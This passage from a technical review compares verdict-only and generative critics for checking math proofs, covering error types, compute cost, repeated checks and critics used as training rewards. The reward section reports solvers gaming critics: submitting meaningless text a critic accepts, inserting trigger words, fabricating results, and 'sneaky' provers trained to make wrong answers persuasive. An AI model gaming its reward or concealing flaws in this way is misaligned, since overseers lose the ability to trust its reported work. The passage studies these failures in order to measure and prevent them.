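| Repaired proofs added | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 |
| Eight checks, all of which must accept | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1 |

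Rewarding the critic for correct verdicts made it stricter with all proofs, and grading its explanations as well made it slightly stricter still. The extra annotations covered difficult proofs, most of them invalid, and the critic became so strict that its balanced F1 fell.

The largest gain came from adding about 1,200 valid proofs to the training data. The original solvers produced these by repairing flawed proofs using the experts' suggestions, and only repairs that strong models approved were kept. The critic then accepted 81.4% of valid proofs, up from 56.8%, and rejected only slightly fewer invalid ones. Its earlier strictness had come largely from the mix of training examples. Repeated checking, added in the last row, raised the rejection rate for invalid proofs by eight percentage points.

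The gain from the repaired proofs is too large to be an accident of the small test set.

### An arithmetic slip

In the ticket problem, the solver takes 25% of 60 to be 20. A verdict-only critic can catch this if its layers have learned what 25% of 60 is, or at least that 20 looks wrong there. A generative critic can redo the calculation in writing and compare its result with the solver's. Writing probably helps most when the calculation takes several steps, but none of these experiments varies the number of steps.

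Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, found that reward models' scores changed significantly when numerical values in solutions were changed. In the same-label comparison, the generative critic did better both on GSM8K, where arithmetic matters most, and on inserted false statements, the category closest to an arithmetic error.

A written check can also test a formula on an example. One ProcessBench solution claims that cos θ = cos(180° − θ). QwQ-32B-Preview tried θ = 30°, found that the two sides have opposite signs, and rejected the step. Strong models still miss some calculation errors in long proofs. These errors account for 13% of the false acceptances of both models that Kong and colleagues examined.

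### A misread condition

Suppose a problem concerns all x with |x| > M and the solver treats only x > M, which leaves out the large negative numbers. Every line of the solution can be correct for x > M, so a critic can find the error only by comparing the solution with the problem statement. A verdict-only critic reads both, but nothing forces it to compare them. A generative critic can restate the condition and check the solution against it, as GenRM did with the word "each" in the cable-subscription problem.

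Xu and colleagues found that removing the problem statement had very little effect on reward models' scores. This suggests that the scores are a poor guide to whether the solver misread the problem, although the experiment removed the whole statement and did not test misread conditions separately.

Generative critics can also overlook a problem's conditions. *DeepCritic* illustrates the benefits of its training with a problem in which four consecutive positive even integers add up to a perfect square. The solver calls the first integer x and the sum y², so that 4x + 12 = y², and claims that y − 2 and y + 2 are both divisible by 4. The claim is correct because x is even, which makes x + 3 odd and y twice an odd number. An untrained model approves the step, but the trained critic overlooks that x is even and rejects the step, arguing that y only has to be even. The paper presents this rejection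 as a success.

The claim is in fact true. If y were 8, x would be 13, which is odd. For x to be even, y must be 2 more than a multiple of 4, which makes both y − 2 and y + 2 divisible by 4. For example, when y = 6, the integers are 6, 8, 10 and 12. The critic's long check dropped the word "even" from the problem.

### A right answer reached by invalid steps

A verdict-only critic trained on outcome labels learns to accept solutions that reach the right answer through a false claim. Training on process labels at least gives it examples of wrong steps that come before right answers. A generative critic can look for a counterexample to the false claim, but solving the problem again doesn't help it find the error, because the final answer is already right.

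In ProcessBench, which used solutions from models of 2024, the share of right-answer solutions that contained a wrong step was 3.5% for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH.

On Omni-MATH, o1-mini did more than solve the problems again and compare final answers. Of the 759 invalid solutions in that set, 259 had the right final answer, so a judge that only compared final answers, and never made a mistake, could reject at most 500 of them, or 66%. But o1-mini found the first wrong step in 74.8%, about 568 solutions, at least 68 of which had the right final answer. The 7-billion-parameter critics, with or without written reasons, found fewer than 66% of the errors, so the same argument doesn't apply to them.

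Giving the correct answer to the model that checks solutions can make a critic's training data worse. *ScalePRM* trained one critic on checks by a model that had the answer and another on checks that combined 16 independent attempts without it. The first critic scored 66.4 and the second 67.5. According to the paper, having the answer led the checking model to approve flawed steps in solutions that ended correctly and to reject sound steps in those that did not. The difference is small, and the two methods also used different amounts of computation.

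None of these experiments compares the two designs only on solutions that reach the right answer. The closest evidence is from Math-Minos, where training on written explanations helped a verdict-only critic recognize such solutions, though only among those it had trained on.

### A missing case

A missing case is hard for a critic that scores steps to catch, because the case has no step of its own. The critic has to lower the score of whichever step contains the claim that the proof is complete. A generative critic can list the cases and check that the solution covers each one, but this catches the error only if the list includes the missing case.

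One proof in *Hard2Verify* had to cover every number α that is not an even integer. The solver wrote α as m + β, where m is an integer, and considered odd m with β between 2/3 and 1. It never considered even m with β between 0 and 1/3, so the proof missed numbers such as 2.2. Seed-OSS-36B, a model prompted to write critiques, approved the step. It also approved a proof that established a claim for one input and then used it for all inputs.

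Among the soundness and sensitivity categories, both critics in the same-label comparison scored lowest on missing conditions and premises, with 52.9 for the critic that gave no written reasons and 61.4 for the one that did. Writing out reasons does not always lead to a higher score, since verdict-only critics averaged 54.4 on this category across Song and colleagues' larger set of models, while prompted open-weight models averaged 51.2. DeepSeek-R1 reached 63.3 on a smaller sample, well below the human score of 81.6.

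Gaps in advanced proofs can be subtle. One proof in Kong and colleagues' collection tries to show that a circle has the shortest perimeter for a given area. It shows that any shortest curve must be a circle but never shows that a shortest curve exists, so it would be incomplete even if every calculation were correct. GPT-5.5 accepted 14 proofs with incomplete arguments, and many of the 51 logical leaps it missed pose a similar difficulty, since the critic has to notice what the solver left out.

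### A valid but unusual method

A verdict-only critic learns which solutions tend to be correct, so it may give a low score to a valid argument unlike any in its training data. Continuation labels could make this worse if the labelling model can't finish an unfamiliar argument. A generative critic can follow the argument line by line, but it may also mark any departure from a particular method as an error. All the claims in this paragraph are inferences.

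PRMBench includes 165 valid solutions that QwQ wrote as alternatives to known ones. Verdict-only critics averaged 95.3 on these, and prompted open-weight models averaged 99.6. The category contains no errors, so a critic that approves everything would get full marks. MetaMath-13B scored 99.5 on this category but only 49.4 overall. A solution can also differ from the known one and still use a common method.

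Neither design is consistently better at accepting valid solutions. In the same-label comparison, the generative critic rejected more valid olympiad solutions than the verdict-only critic. In *Hard2Verify*, the strong prompted models rejected far fewer than the verdict-only critics. When GPT-5.5 rejected valid proofs, it was mostly over missing detail and notation, not method. Intern-S2 rejected five valid proofs because it interpreted a term or convention differently. In one example of this mistake, a judge expects a proof to build a standard family of sets from open intervals and rejects one that uses closed intervals, although both give the same family.

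### The two designs compared

In this table, "moderate" evidence is a fairly direct measurement of the case with a confounding factor, and "weak" evidence is isolated examples, counts without totals, or inference from a related test.

| Test case | Verdict-only critic | Generative critic |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic slip | Catches some, and its score responds to changed numbers. Moderate. | Catches more with the same labels, but strong models still miss some in proofs. Moderate. |
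| Misread condition | Probably misses many, since reward scores barely depend on the problem statement. Weak. | Can catch them by restating the condition, but can also lose track of it. Weak. |
| Right answer, invalid steps | Depends on the labels, and outcome labels teach it to accept. Moderate for the effect of labels, weak for detection rates. | Some models catch them, as o1-mini must have done. Moderate for o1-mini, weak for trained critics. |
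| Missing case | Does poorly on missing conditions. Moderate for inserted errors, weak for proofs. | Does somewhat better with the same labels, but even GPT-5.5 accepts incomplete proofs. Moderate for inserted errors, weak for an advantage on proofs. |
| Valid but unusual method | May reject what it has not seen before. Weak. | May be too strict. Moderate for strictness about detail in GPT-5.5, weak for unusual methods. |

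## What checking costs and what repeated checks add

A written check often catches more errors than a score alone, but it takes much more computing time. A language model can read a finished solution in one pass, processing the tokens in parallel, because all the text already exists. It has to write a check one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it.

The arithmetic needed for a check depends mainly on the model's size and the text's length. A model with P parameters performs roughly 2P operations per token, so a critic with 1.5 billion parameters needs about 3 × 10¹² operations to read a 1,000-token solution. A critic with 32 billion parameters needs about 3.2 × 10¹⁴ operations to write a 5,000-token check.

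### Choosing among 32 solutions

In *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) measured how much computation verdict-only and generative critics use on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME. Their solver was a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter verdict-only critic with a ranking loss, using ten solutions to each of about 11,400 problems. For the generative critic, they used the model from *Heimdall* (Shi and Jin, 2025), which was the same size as the solver and had been trained by rewarding correct verdicts.

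These are the average costs for one problem, with times on a single H100 chip:

| Task | Operations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Writing 32 solutions | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 1,434 seconds |
| Scoring each with the verdict-only critic | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 1.66 seconds |
| One written check of each | 3.1 × 10¹⁶ | not reported |
| Two written checks of each | 6.2 × 10¹⁶ | 3,424 seconds |

One round of written checks took 76 times as many operations as the scores, mostly because Heimdall has about 21 times as many parameters as the verdict-only critic. A verdict-only critic of Heimdall's size would have needed a little over a quarter of the operations of a written check. The gap in time is much wider, about 2,000-fold for two written checks, because the chip spends much of its time moving data while the model generates one token at a time.

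The cheap scores were useful, but not by themselves. This table also includes GPQA, a collection of graduate-level science questions:

| Way of choosing among 32 solutions | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (a single solution) | 67.0% | 51.9% | 56.9% |
| Best-of-32 | 79.1% | 60.8% | 63.9% |
| Majority answer | 83.4% | 66.6% | 63.5% |
| Votes weighted by score | 85.6% | 68.8% | 65.0% |
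| Average score, with a penalty for rare answers | 85.5% | 69.1% | 65.6% |

Best-of-32 picks the solution with the highest score, so it can fail on a problem if the critic badly overrates one wrong solution. Cobbe and colleagues suspected this weakness in their 2021 critics. A single overrated solution doesn't affect the majority answer, but the majority answer fails when the solver keeps making the same mistake. Combining the two methods helps because they fail for different reasons.

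The weighted vote adds up the scores of all the solutions that share an answer. The other combination, which Shi and Jin proposed, values an answer a at

mean score of a − α × ln N / (n_a + 1)

Here N is the number of solutions, n_a is the number that end in a, and α is 0.5 in Montgomery and colleagues' experiments. This is the version for one score per solution. Suppose a solver writes ten solutions to a problem whose answer is 12:

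| Answer | Scores | Total score | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 | 3.2 | 0.57 |
| 15 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.37 |

The majority answer is 15 and best-of-10 returns 20, but both combinations return 12.

On AIME 2025, the best combination beat the majority answer by 2.5 percentage points, or less than one problem out of 30. The paper's margins of error account for random variation in the solver's solutions, but not for the small number of problems. However, the combinations beat the majority answer on all four test sets, so the advantage is probably real.

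### When written checks are worth the money

Montgomery and colleagues then gave both critics the same total budget for writing and judging solutions, and combined each critic's scores with the answer counts. Heimdall did best with two checks per solution, overtaking the verdict-only critic at about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, or 22.5 minutes, per problem. By the figures above, that many operations would be enough for about 34 solutions with verdict-only scores, or eight solutions with two written checks each. With one check per solution, Heimdall did not catch up even with 128 solutions.

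The paper's largest reported lead for the verdict-only critic, 15.3 points at 13.8 minutes, is less impressive because, by the published timings, the generative system had just enough time to write one solution and check it twice, so it had no other solutions to choose from. At 15.7 minutes, about enough for four solutions, the lead was 2.8 points.

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, studied how to divide a budget when solver and critic are the same size. If the solver writes S solutions, the critic checks each one V times, and a check is λ times as long as a solution, the cost is

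C = S(1 + λV)

where one unit is the cost of writing a solution. In the main experiment λ was 2, so a solution with 32 checks cost as much as 65 solutions without any. Counting only solutions, the critic looked efficient, because it matched the majority answer with a quarter as many. Counting the checks as well, it needed eight times the compute. The same pattern appeared with other models:

| Model | Problems | Compute to match the majority answer | Compute for a larger gain |
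|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained as a critic | MATH | 8 times | 128 times, for 3.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, trained as a critic | MATH | 64 times | 512 times, for 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | MATH | 4 times | 64 times, for 1.7% |
| QwQ-32B, prompted | AIME 2025 | 4 times | 16 times, for 2.5% |

Checks become worthwhile at high budgets because the majority answer stops improving, which happened at around 128 solutions for the small Llama model. Checks also help more on hard problems, where the right answer is often in the minority. On the hardest MATH problems, the relative improvement was up to 30%. On AIME 2024, the trained Llama critic nearly doubled the majority answer's accuracy but used 256 times the compute.

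Even then, a developer with a larger budget should increase the number of solutions faster than the number of checks per solution. Singhi and colleagues found that the best number of solutions grows as C^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution as C^0.39, where C is the compute budget. With ten times the budget, a developer should write about 3.7 times as many solutions and check each about 2.5 times as often. Shi and Jin also recommend increasing the number of solutions more often than the number of checks, because a critic cannot select a right answer that the solver never wrote.

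With enough compute and a strong critic, the gain can be large. On AIME 2025, Shi and Jin's solver got 54.2% of problems right with one solution each, and taking the majority answer from many solutions levelled off at 70%. Using their critic, Heimdall, to check each of 256 solutions 64 times raised accuracy to 83.3%, but required more than 16,000 written checks per problem. At least one of the 256 solutions was right on 93.3% of the problems, so on some problems a right answer was available but not selected.

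*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) uses the critic to help choose among possible next steps while the solver is still writing, then has the finished solutions vote on the answer. Relying moderately on the critic's scores tended to work best, although the best setting varied across datasets. With a fixed budget of 36, the method usually did best with six to nine solutions and four to six candidates for each step.

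Another approach is to have the critic use the whole set of solutions when scoring each one. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) reports that this made the critic's scores better estimates of correctness and improved best-of-N selection.

Developers can also spend the money for checking on the solver instead. On the mathematics problems in *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026), letting the solver reason for longer at the start was more efficient than checking its work afterwards. If the solver had already finished, the best policy was to check only selected solutions.

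### Proofs have no majority answer

These comparisons don't settle how to check proofs, which usually have no final answers to group by. Two valid proofs of the same theorem may have almost no sentences in common, and Shi and Jin acknowledge that grouping proofs is not straightforward.

A developer can still use best-of-N for proofs, but there is no vote to protect against a single overrated proof. Yang and colleagues tested their ProofVerifier critics this way, having them choose from 48 human-labelled proofs for each of 18 competition problems. Scores that take little compute are also less attractive if they are unreliable, and the verdict-only step critics in *Hard2Verify* judged olympiad solutions poorly. Developers therefore tend to use written checks of proofs, and often many of them. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, note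 that DeepSeekMath-V2's system checks each candidate proof 64 times, so a single olympiad problem can take thousands of model calls.

### Averaging checks or requiring every one to pass

The simplest way to use repeated checks is to average their scores, as GenRM did. A stricter rule is to accept a proof only if it passes every check. This rule is called "pessimistic verification", but Shi and Jin use the same name for something different, their penalty on rare answers.

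Suppose each check of a flawed proof catches the flaw 40% of the time, each check of a valid proof wrongly rejects it 5% of the time, and the checks are independent. If every check must pass, k checks catch the flaw with probability 1 − 0.6ᵏ and reject a valid proof with probability 1 − 0.95ᵏ:

| Checks | Flawed proofs caught | Valid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 5% |
| 2 | 64% | 9.8% |
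| 4 | 87.0% | 18.5% |
| 8 | 98.3% | 33.7% |

A majority vote over nine checks would catch the flaw only 26.7% of the time, less often than a single check, because most checks miss it. Averaging the checks still works well for ranking proofs, since flawed ones would average about 0.60 and valid ones about 0.95. It also allows rules between the two extremes, such as rejecting a proof when at least two of eight checks object, which would catch 89.4% of flawed proofs and reject only 5.7% of valid ones.

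In Huang and colleagues' tests on 300 olympiad proofs, majority voting among checks made almost no difference, but results improved steadily when a proof had to pass every check. Voting did help Heimdall, whose accuracy on AIME 2024 solutions rose from 94.5% to 97.5% with 64 checks. These results are compatible because most of Heimdall's individual checks were already right.

Requiring every check to pass can save money, because the system can stop at the first rejection. In the example, a flawed proof would need about 2.5 checks on average and a valid one 6.7, instead of eight each. Huang and colleagues build on this by checking the whole proof first, then its halves, then its quarters, and rejecting the proof as soon as a check finds an error. With at most seven checks per proof, GPT-5-mini caught 84.2% of the invalid proofs. The published scores imply that it caught about 67% with one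 ordinary check. It also accepted fewer of the valid proofs, down from 92.3% to 85.7%.

Some of those extra rejections were justified. When the researchers reviewed 20 proofs that graders had marked valid but GPT-5-mini had rejected, they found a critical error in 10 of them. They found one in 9 of 20 such proofs for GPT-5 and in 8 of 10 for Gemini 3 Pro. Only 1 of 20 rejections by the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B was justified, so a weak critic's extra rejections are mostly mistakes.

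### Flaws that every check misses

Kong and colleagues required all eight checks by their trained critic to pass. If every invalid proof had the same chance of rejection, every valid proof had the same chance of acceptance, and the checks were independent, the results would have been very different from what they measured:

| | One check | Eight checks, predicted | Eight checks, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
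| Invalid proofs rejected | 77.0% | 99.999% | 85.0% |
| Valid proofs accepted | 81.4% | 19.3% | 79.4% |

The repeated checks caught far fewer additional errors than predicted, but they also rejected far fewer valid proofs than predicted, because the critic usually gives the same proof the same verdict. One check rejects 18.6% of valid proofs on average, and at least one of eight checks rejects 20.6%. If the single-check rate also holds for the eight checks, valid proofs that are rejected at least once are rejected in about 90% of checks. A single check accepts 23% of invalid proofs, and all eight checks accept 15%, so about two thirds of the single-check false acceptances come from proofs that the critic accepts every time.

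The test had only 94 proofs. The percentages are consistent with 34 valid and 60 invalid proofs. If that was the split, the eight checks caught about five more invalid proofs and lost less than one valid proof. Even with so few proofs, sampling error cannot explain the gap between the result and the prediction.

The result could arise even if the checks did not influence one another, because proofs differ in difficulty. Suppose 85% of the invalid proofs have flaws that each check independently has a 90.6% chance of catching, and the other 15% have flaws that no check catches. One check would then reject 77.0% of the invalid proofs and eight would reject 85.0%, the same rates as measured.

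The missed flaws could be hard for any reader to find, or this critic could be especially bad at finding them. Running the same critic again can't distinguish these explanations, but giving the proofs to a different critic or an expert could. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) reports a similar difficulty when one critic judges several solutions to the same problem. The critic's mistakes cluster by problem, but the data can't separate shared errors from differences in how hard the problems are to judge.

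For someone deciding whether to buy more checks, the explanation matters less than the diminishing returns. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, gives each flaw its own probability α of escaping a check. A randomly chosen flaw then survives k checks with probability

m_k = E[αᵏ]

where E is the average over flaws. The early checks remove the obvious flaws, so later ones face mostly flaws that are good at escaping. In one simulated case, half the solutions are right, a check misses 30% of the wrong ones on average, and no right solution is rejected. After five checks, the independent calculation predicts that 99.8% of accepted solutions are right, but with a correlation of 0.3 between checks the figure is 95.3%. After ten checks it is still only 98.2%.

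Repeating a check doesn't help with flaws that the critic always misses. If a proof must pass every check, more checks can make the accepted proofs less trustworthy, because each one rejects some valid proofs. For example, suppose half the proofs in a pool are valid, and each check passes a valid proof 95% of the time, always catches the same 85% of the flawed proofs and never catches the rest. Then 86% of the accepted proofs are valid after one check, 82% after eight and about a third after 50.

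Kong and colleagues' critic was not in that situation. Its measured rates imply that, in a pool with equal numbers of valid and invalid proofs, 78% of accepted proofs would be valid after one check and 84% after eight. That is a useful but modest improvement for up to eight times as much checking.

General models also keep missing some flaws even when they repeat a check. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, collected 100 mathematics papers with 109 errors that their authors had later disclosed. After checking each paper eight times, GPT-5.4 mini still missed roughly 40% of the errors. On 16 research-level proofs in which referees had identified 24 errors, GPT-5.5 found 54% of the errors in one check, and repeating the check added almost nothing.

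Changing the checking method helped more. GPT-5.5 found 66% of the errors in one run and 71% with repeated runs when it rewrote each proof as small modules with explicit premises and checked each module separately. In one run, the modular method found only about three more errors than the other method, but it also did better on the 100 papers.

The pattern extends to programming. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) reports that, with eight solutions per problem, increasing the number of verdicts on each solution from one to eight raised accuracy from about 43% to 48%. Perfect selection among the eight solutions would have reached 54%.

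Han recommends checks that differ in model, method or source of evidence. A critic from another model family may be especially useful when the solver would otherwise check itself. In one study Han cites, 14 open models let through an average of 64.5% of their own errors but caught the same errors when someone else presented them. Different models also share blind spots, though. In another study he cites, nine leading models from seven families together provided only about as much information as two independent judges.

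## Using a critic as the reward that trains the solver

When a critic supplies the reward, training makes the solver more likely to write solutions that the critic scores highly. This doesn't happen when the critic only chooses among finished solutions. If the critic accepts a certain kind of invalid solution, the solver may start writing more solutions of that kind, and the error rates that developers measured before training no longer apply.

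### How much of the signal survives

Suppose the reward is 1 when the critic accepts a solution and 0 when it rejects one. Let ρ⁺ be the false-acceptance rate, ρ⁻ the false-rejection rate, and r* the true reward, which is 1 for a valid solution and 0 for an invalid one. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a synthesis of 58 studies, give the expected reward as

ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) r*

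In Kong and colleagues' tests on advanced proofs, the general model gpt-oss-120b accepted 61.3% of the invalid proofs and rejected 4.8% of the valid ones. If an accepted proof receives a reward of 1 and a rejected one 0, invalid proofs average 0.613 and valid ones 0.952. Methods such as GRPO compare each solution with the average of its group, so the 0.613 common to both has no effect on training. That leaves a difference of 0.339, about a third of what a perfect critic would provide. This difference, known as Youden's index or J, equals the critic's accuracy on valid solutions plus its accuracy on invalid ones, minus 1.

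GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, σ. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the expected gap between valid and invalid solutions then becomes J/σ. If half the proofs are valid, the example critic gives a gap of 0.82, which is 41% of the perfect critic's gap of 2. If only a tenth are valid, that share falls to 21%. The same error rates therefore weaken the training signal more on hard problems, where most attempts fail.

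A weaker signal could change where training ends up or only how long it takes. If p is the solver's share of invalid solutions and η is the learning rate, the simplest version of Rad and colleagues' analysis gives

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p² (1 − p)²

When J is positive, p falls towards zero. When J is zero, training favours neither valid nor invalid solutions, and when J is negative, the solver comes to produce mostly invalid ones. Compared with a perfect critic, a critic with a J of 0.5 needs roughly twice as many training steps by their estimate, so the example critic would need about three times as many.

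In practice, developers stop training at some point. Rad and colleagues trained a small model on Python problems and added random errors to the rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model scored 20.8 with clean rewards. With a J of 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances. So J alone does not determine the score, even when the errors are random.

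### When the solver learns what passes

The formula assumes that every invalid solution has the same 61.3% chance of passing. Real critics make more consistent mistakes. Suppose instead that 40% of the solver's invalid proofs have a flaw the critic never notices, and the rest pass 35.5% of the time:

| Proof | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Valid | 0.952 |
| Invalid, with a flaw the critic never notices | 1.000 |
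| Invalid, with another flaw | 0.355 |

The overall false-acceptance rate is still 61.3% and J is still 0.339, but the highest reward now goes to a kind of invalid proof. Training would first remove the other flaws, which is progress. Once the only flaws left are ones the critic misses, the false-acceptance rate is 100%, J is −0.048, and training favours invalid proofs over valid ones.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of failure on sums with decimals, where a program can compute the right answer. They deliberately added errors to the reward and trained two small models. Random errors mostly just slowed training, as did consistent false rejections, even extreme ones. When the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, one solver learned to answer in Chinese and then improved.

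Consistent false acceptances did more harm. When the checker accepted answers that were close to the right one, by about step 50 it was accepting almost every answer, and the solver stopped improving. In other runs, the checker accepted any answer that contained a particular word. Accuracy was 85.6% with correct rewards. With one word, it stalled at 64.3%, and the solver added the word to mostly sound working. With another, it fell to 0.6%, and the word belonged to a style of answer that replaced the working with made-up results.

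Egashira and colleagues could partly explain such differences by how common a rewarded habit was at the start and whether it tended to accompany right answers. Habits that were common at the start led to collapse if they went with wrong answers and to a plateau if they went with right ones. Rare habits that went with wrong answers usually disappeared.

A checker's initial error rate poorly predicted how good a solver it would train. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer mistakes at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but it produced worse solvers. Where the solver's progress would have plateaued, using a perfect checker at every tenth step was enough to make the progress delayed instead of stalled. Preventing a collapse required a perfect checker at every second step.

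Gupta and Joshi also find, across the wider literature, that reward errors do little harm when they are random or when the solver cannot learn to trigger them. In one study they cite, a solver scored 72.0% on MATH problems after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% after training with clean rewards. In another, incomplete program tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but hardly changed performance on new problems.

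There are exceptions. A Llama model collapsed when 30% of questions had reversed rewards, and reversing the rewards of just 10% of individual solutions lowered a different solver's score by 3.0 to 4.7 points. The damage is often worse when the solver can trigger the reward errors. With one language model as the judge, five of ten training runs on MATH collapsed, mostly to outputs with no solution. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a solver used a Qwen model.

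A critic can also become less effective as the solver improves, even if the solver doesn't exploit it. Gupta and Joshi cite a critic that had no reference answers and rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from a weaker solver but only 17% of those from a stronger one. If it rejected 4.8% of the valid solutions in both cases, J (the share of wrong solutions rejected minus the share of valid ones rejected) would fall from 0.63 to 0.12.

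### How DeepSeekMath-V2 trains its solver

DeepSeekMath-V2 deals with this by retraining the critic as the solver improves. The critic scores each of the solver's proofs 0, 0.5 or 1, and that score is the solver's basic reward.

Shao and colleagues found that the solver was a laxer judge than the separate critic. It could improve a proof when it received objections, but when it wrote and assessed a proof in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the critic could easily find flaws. They therefore made the solver follow each proof with an assessment and a score of its own, and added a reward for getting these right:

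R = R_format × (0.76 s + 0.24 × R_score × R_meta)

Here s is the critic's score for the proof, R_score is 1 minus the distance between the two scores, and R_meta rates the solver's written assessment in the same way as a critique. If the format is right and R_meta is 1, some possible rewards are:

| Critic's score | Solver's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
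| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The solver gets some reward for admitting a fatal error, none for hiding one, and far more for writing a correct proof, so it does best by finding and repairing its errors before it finishes. However, the reward measures agreement with the critic, not honesty. If the solver notices a fatal flaw that the critic misses, admitting it lowers the reward from 1 to 0.76.

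Each round trains the critic first, then trains the solver to write proofs, starting from the critic's parameters. Some of the solver's new proofs contain flaws that the critic usually overlooks. If the critic notices a certain flaw in one check out of ten, at least one of 64 independent checks will find it 99.9% of the time, and about six will on average. If meta-verification confirms enough of these objections, the proof becomes a training example with a low score. The next critic is rewarded for finding such flaws in a single check, where the previous one needed many. Automatic labelling therefore keeps the critic ahead of the solver, as long as the critic finds the flaw at least occasionally. Because the solver starts from the critic's parameters, the two may share some blind spots.

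Experts graded some of the 2025 results, and the system's own critic graded others:

| Test | Graded by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | Experts | 5 of 6 problems solved |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | Experts | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another |
| Putnam 2024, for undergraduates | Experts | 118 of 120 points |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | Experts | Ahead of Google DeepMind's DeepThink on the basic half, competitive on the advanced half |
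| 91 problems at the level of China's high school league | Its own critic | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects |
| 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 International Olympiad | Its own critic | Proofs improved with repeated revision |

The first two results were good enough for gold medals, and the best human score on that Putnam was 90. The expert grades are much stronger evidence than the critic's grades, because the solver had trained to score well with this critic and its competitors had not. The expert grades show that the solver had not merely learned to exploit the critic's errors.

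The results from the three competitions don't show how much the training reward contributed, because they also reflect a search for better proofs. For each problem, the system started with 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times, and refined the best for up to 16 rounds. The experts then graded the highest-scoring proofs.

### Clearer solutions and more persuasive mistakes

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), an earlier paper from OpenAI, studied how training against a critic affects people's ability to check solutions. It used grade-school math problems, which were already easy for the best models of the time, and found that rewarding a solver only for correct answers could make its solutions harder to follow.

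The remedy was to train a small critic together with two kinds of solver. The "helpful" solver was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the critic, and the "sneaky" solver for incorrect solutions that convinced it. The critic learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones and became harder to fool over successive rounds.

As training went on, people with limited time to check the solutions judged the helpful solver's work more accurately and the sneaky solver's less accurately. Training solvers to convince a critic therefore made correct solutions clearer and wrong ones more persuasive. The known answers determined which of these effects the training rewarded. Without known answers, developers can't be sure whether they are getting clearer correct solutions or more persuasive wrong ones.

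The clearer solutions were also somewhat less accurate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid this loss by leaving the solver unchanged and training a separate "translator" to rewrite its solutions in a form that is easier to check. Half the time, the translator has to argue for a wrong answer instead, and it is given the right answer so that it knows what to avoid without solving the problem. The paper proves that the game is in equilibrium exactly when the translator is faithful to the solver's answer and the critic accepts correct answers and rejects incorrect ones. Actual training may not reach this equilibrium.

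### Which kind of critic holds up better as a reward

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence in favour of verdict-only critics. Its critics only had to decide whether a solver's final answer matched a known one, which is easier than judging a proof. A rule-based program checked each answer first, and the critic then checked those the program rejected.

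With a small general model as a generative critic, the solver averaged 57.3% on six test sets, compared with 55.0% when it trained with the rules alone. Fine-tuning this critic improved its accuracy on a fixed set of answers but made it a worse reward, and the best version of the solver trained with it scored 55.6%. After about 450 training steps, the fine-tuned critic's rewards rose sharply while GPT-4o judged the same answers to be getting worse, because the solver had learned to submit meaningless text that the critic accepted.

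xVerify, a verdict-only critic, stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's judgments throughout its training run. In a separate test, it rejected nearly all manipulated answers, whereas some generative critics accepted more than half of certain kinds. Huang and colleagues suggest that a written check gives misleading text more opportunity to influence the verdict. However, xVerify also differed from the fine-tuned critic in size and training data, so the output format may not explain the whole difference.

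Verdict-only critics can also fail as rewards when they have to judge reasoning. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a solver trained against a step-level critic fell from 71.1% to 31.2% on GSM8K. In another, rephrasing the solver's responses removed 43% of the reward gained in training, so much of the gain had come from wording.

*RL Tango* (2025) provides evidence for generative critics. It alternates between training a solver and a generative critic, updating the solver three times for each update to the critic. The critic judges every step, but its reward depends only on its verdict on the whole solution. Early on, most solutions were wrong and the critic began to reject everything, so *RL Tango* gave more weight to the rarer correct solutions.

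After 200 training steps, the solver averaged 46.1% on five mathematics tests, compared with 37.0% for a solver rewarded only on its final answers. It also did better than solvers trained with a verdict-only outcome critic or with PRIME, whose verdict-only critic keeps learning during training. The paper argues that generative critics are harder to exploit because their verdicts vary from one check to the next. Huang and colleagues, however, consider the written check a weakness.

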